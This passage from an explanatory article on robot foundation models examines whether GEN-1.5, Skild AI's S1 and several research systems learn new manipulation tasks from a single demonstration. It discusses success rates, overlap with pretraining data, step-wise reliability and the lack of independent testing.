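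That doesn't disqualify GEN-1.5 as a general learner, since such a learner is supposed to use what it already knows. But it is hard to tell how much the model had left to learn from the demonstration. If pretraining included thousands of people opening jars, a demonstration of opening a jar only has to select a behaviour the model already has, much as the words "open the jar" would.

The 59% doesn't show whether the model learned the tasks from the examples or already knew them from pretraining. Generalist AI says it didn't deliberately include the ten tasks in the pretraining data, but also that it chose its examples without regard to what the data contained. The data comes from homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open zips and jars. The company searched for near matches to the dustpan behaviour but didn't report doing the same for the ten tasks. Running the model on the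 same tasks with no example would help answer the question. If it opened the jar nearly as often, that would suggest the model learned very little from the example.

Even so, the result is an advance in how people can use robots. Li Yuan quotes Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, as calling learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics. Xiao also calls GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

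### One video of a ten-minute task

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, presents a model that learns a task from a video of a person doing it by hand. The video contains no robot commands, so the model has to infer how the robot's arms can produce the same result. The tasks take up to ten minutes and include potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The company says none of these tasks appeared in the training data.

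In the plant test, staff recorded the video from 9:16 to 9:22 in the evening, and the robot started work at 9:27. The usual method would have required hours of teleoperation and a training run.

To measure how much the video helped, Skild AI trained two sets of policies with the same design and training data. One set received a video of the task and the other a written instruction. With 1,000 hours of training data, the policies given written instructions did better on familiar tasks, succeeding 53% of the time compared with 43% for those given videos. The video-prompted policies moved ahead as the company added data. With 100,000 hours, they had a 66% success rate on unseen tasks, compared with 9% for the policies given written instructions.

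Robots may be able to do better than 9% with instructions in words. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks for π0.7, which takes instructions in words, sometimes one step at a time. The two companies used different tasks and scoring, so we can't rank their models. But the gap between 9% and 66% may be partly due to how little the written instructions helped.

### What 66% means for a whole task

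Skild AI's 66% is an average success rate per step. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the situation so that every later step could still be scored.

If a task has ten steps, each succeeds 66% of the time independently of the others, and nobody helps, the robot completes the task in

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6% of attempts. This is an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and some are much easier than others. The robot may also get a second chance. Suppose it can repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success. The rate per step then rises to 1 − 0.34² = 88%, and the rate for all ten steps to about 29%. With two repeats per step, it would be about 67%.

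Skild AI says S1 often tries again after a mistake, but doesn't say whether the 66% already includes these second attempts. Trying again can fix some mistakes, such as dropping a spoon, but not others, such as breaking an egg.

Skild AI also fine-tuned the language-prompted policy on 1 to 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of the new tasks. It estimates that about 380 demonstrations gave the same 66% success rate as one video, while 2,000 gave 86%. Using one video instead of 380 demonstrations saves the robot's owner a lot of work. But ten independent steps at 86% would all succeed about 22% of the time, 14 times as often as at 66%, so an owner who needs reliable results on long tasks may still have to collect data.

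MT3's 78% and GEN-1.5's 59% are success rates for whole tasks, though very short ones. Placing S1 between them would be a mistake.

### Changing the scene

Skild AI also tested how much the surroundings could change before the policies failed, with five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Objects shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| 3 | Objects shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
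| 4 | Different objects with the same uses, and height differences of about 15 cm |
| 5 | Half of the actions require the other arm |

In one test, the company chose a task from the training data and made the scene increasingly different from the training conditions. Performance fell for both the video-prompted and language-prompted policies, but at level 5 of these changes it fell up to three times as much for the language-prompted policy. Someone can record a new video to suit the changed scene, while the written instruction stays the same.

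In the other test, the training conditions stayed fixed and the scene differed more and more from the video. The robot coped with moved and replaced objects, and its success rate fell substantially only at level 5. So it seems to rely on the person's plan, but it doesn't simply copy the path of their hands. If the plan no longer works because the cup is on the other side, the robot has more trouble finding a plan of its own.

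In a few of Skild AI's examples, the robot did more than copy the video. When no watering can was available, it watered the plant with a cup. When the person in the video dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot lowered its own egg carefully. The company gives no success rates for these cases.

The best evidence that a robot has learned a new movement this way is that S1 flipped a pancake after watching a video of a person doing it. In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company then searched its millions of hours of data for any kind of flipping and found none. If the search was thorough, S1 learned a movement from the video that it hadn't practised. As with Generalist AI's dustpan, though, the search could have missed a short action that nobody had labelled. Pathak also said the model wasn't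 quite ready for people's homes.

A video doesn't show how hard the person presses, which matters for tasks such as wiping or tightening a lid. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) therefore adds the changing contact forces to the example, so the robot can copy the pressure as well as the path.

### Did anyone train the models to learn this way?

Generalist AI says it pretrained GEN-1.5 on continuous stretches of recorded activity, without arranging them into examples followed by attempts. The company was surprised that a single example worked at all, because the jump from the end of the example to the robot's own scene is unlike anything in the training data.

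Skild AI trained S1 to learn a new task from one demonstration. In the training data, only a demonstration showed which task to do, so the network had to learn to use it.

Chris Paxton, who writes a newsletter on robot learning, mostly agrees with the second account. He writes in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that in-context learning doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it, which leaves room for exceptions. He wrote the article after GEN-1.5 came out and discusses the model in it.

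If in-context learning emerges from enough varied experience, a company that keeps adding skills to one network may end up with a general learner without aiming for one. But the company could add skills for years and still have a robot that can't learn from an example if that ability has to be trained deliberately.

The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. Generalist AI suggests that the ability could come from repetition in physical work. Someone who packs ten identical boxes provides an example with the first box and nine chances to use it. A network will predict the person's next movement better if it uses the recording of the previous box. If so, the recordings trained GEN-1.5 to learn from examples, although no engineer planned it. Researchers could test this by removing repetitive work from the pretraining data and checking whether the ability disappears.

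General language models provide some evidence that robots don't need special training to learn a new task from one demonstration. Jiqizhixin's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) reports on RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. RoboICL gives GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has done, without changing the model's weights or training a separate policy for the task. But the model's pretraining probably included robot data, and it certainly included far more practice with examples in text than any robot model has had.

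### How many tasks it takes

In the university study *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) directly tested what in-context learning depends on. They built a network called Behavior Prompting Policy and published its code and data. They trained it on pairs of demonstrations that showed the same task with the objects in different places. The network received one demonstration as an example and had to predict the actions in the other.

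*In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) had already introduced a model that let a real robot do new tasks this way. Its training data covered only 29 tasks and six basic movements, too few to measure how the number of tasks affects the result. To get more tasks, Patel and colleagues used software to generate up to 2,000 different drawings. The network then had to copy 50 new drawings by people, each from one demonstration and with the board turned to a different angle.

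With the full set of training drawings, its error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only a picture of the finished drawing. With few training drawings, it couldn't copy new ones well, and its error kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 drawings. For a fixed total number of demonstrations, recording a few demonstrations each of many drawings worked better than recording many demonstrations each of a few drawings.

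Simulated tasks with bowls, drawers and a stove required less variety, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for an example to help. On new sequences of two familiar actions, the network had a success rate up to 20.8% higher than a policy given written instructions. The advantage was largest when training had never included the second action on its own in the changed scene.

The researchers also tested a case with very little variety, using only three ways of folding a sweater. A policy given written instructions succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts, while the one that learned from examples succeeded in 59. The latter sometimes did the wrong fold well. Training on only three tasks did little to teach the network to use the details of the example, and those details seem to have led it to make mistakes.

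This is the clearest evidence so far that training on more tasks can produce the ability to learn new ones. It also agrees with Harlow's finding that monkeys need a variety of problems, preferably ones they can't solve from memory. The number of tasks matters, but so does how they are presented. A company that trains its robot on 1,000 skills may not get the same benefit if the robot can always tell the task from the scene.

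The network's ability was narrow, like the monkeys'. It could copy drawings after training on drawings, and the new tasks with bowls and drawers only combined familiar actions. Patel and colleagues write that testing whether one example can teach an entirely new movement would require a different benchmark.

### Looking up the right moment

Patel and colleagues also examined how the network uses the demonstration. At each moment, it gives most weight to the part of the demonstration that best matches the current scene, then uses what comes next as a guide. When the researchers erased part of a drawing halfway through, the network returned to the matching earlier part of the demonstration and continued from there.

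So Behavior Prompting Policy also uses lookup. MT3 selects a recording once and replays it, while this network keeps tracking its place in the example and adjusts its movements to the new scene. It learned to match and adjust by training on many tasks, whereas MT3's engineers designed most of that procedure. Lookup and general learning are therefore compatible. The network is a better candidate for general learning because more training tasks improved how it used a new example.

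### Weights that change during the task

NVIDIA researchers found another way to use an example. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, added small networks to a robot foundation model, whose weights keep changing while the robot watches and acts. At each time step *t*, the computer updates these weights, *W*, by

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η* ∇‖*f*(*K*ₜ) − *V*ₜ‖²

*K*ₜ and *V*ₜ are two encodings of the current moment, *f* is the small network with its present weights, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. By learning to map *K*ₜ to *V*ₜ, the small network stores information about that moment, which the policy can use later. The main weights stay fixed, but the small network's weights change, so this isn't strictly in-context learning. Still, nobody has to collect a dataset or start a training run.

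The method lets the model use more than four minutes of experience. Jiang and colleagues tested it on assembling electronic circuits in 80 configurations. They trained the model on 20 of these, using recordings of the robot paired with videos of people building the same circuit. Then they showed the robot one video of a configuration it hadn't trained on and gave it the instruction "assemble circuit", which was the same for every configuration. It built the right circuit in 6 of 10 attempts, while a comparison model with another kind of memory never did.

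Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88%. The new circuits were also variations on one task, with similar parts and movements. When the researchers described the circuit in words instead, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, so the video had no clear advantage. Words can specify a circuit well but are much less useful for explaining a movement such as flipping a pancake.

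### Tests by outsiders

Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a test of GEN-1.5 or S1. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that Skild has not published a technical report, the number of trials, a margin of error or a comparison with another company's model. The public can't run S1. Patel and colleagues' experiments support the claim that varied training makes in-context learning possible, but they used a much smaller network and can't confirm the companies' success rates.

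The problem extends beyond these models. Paxton (2026) wrote in December that robotics is progressing fast but that it is still very hard to tell reliably what works. He quoted Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who called evaluation "the bottleneck".

A fair test would use tasks that an outsider chose after the company had finished training, and would count only those the robot completed without human help. The tester could also sometimes show the robot a video of a different task from the one the scene suggests. Suppose a plant, a pot and a coffee filter are on the table, and the video shows someone making coffee. If the robot pots the plant, it has guessed the task from the scene and learned nothing from the demonstration.
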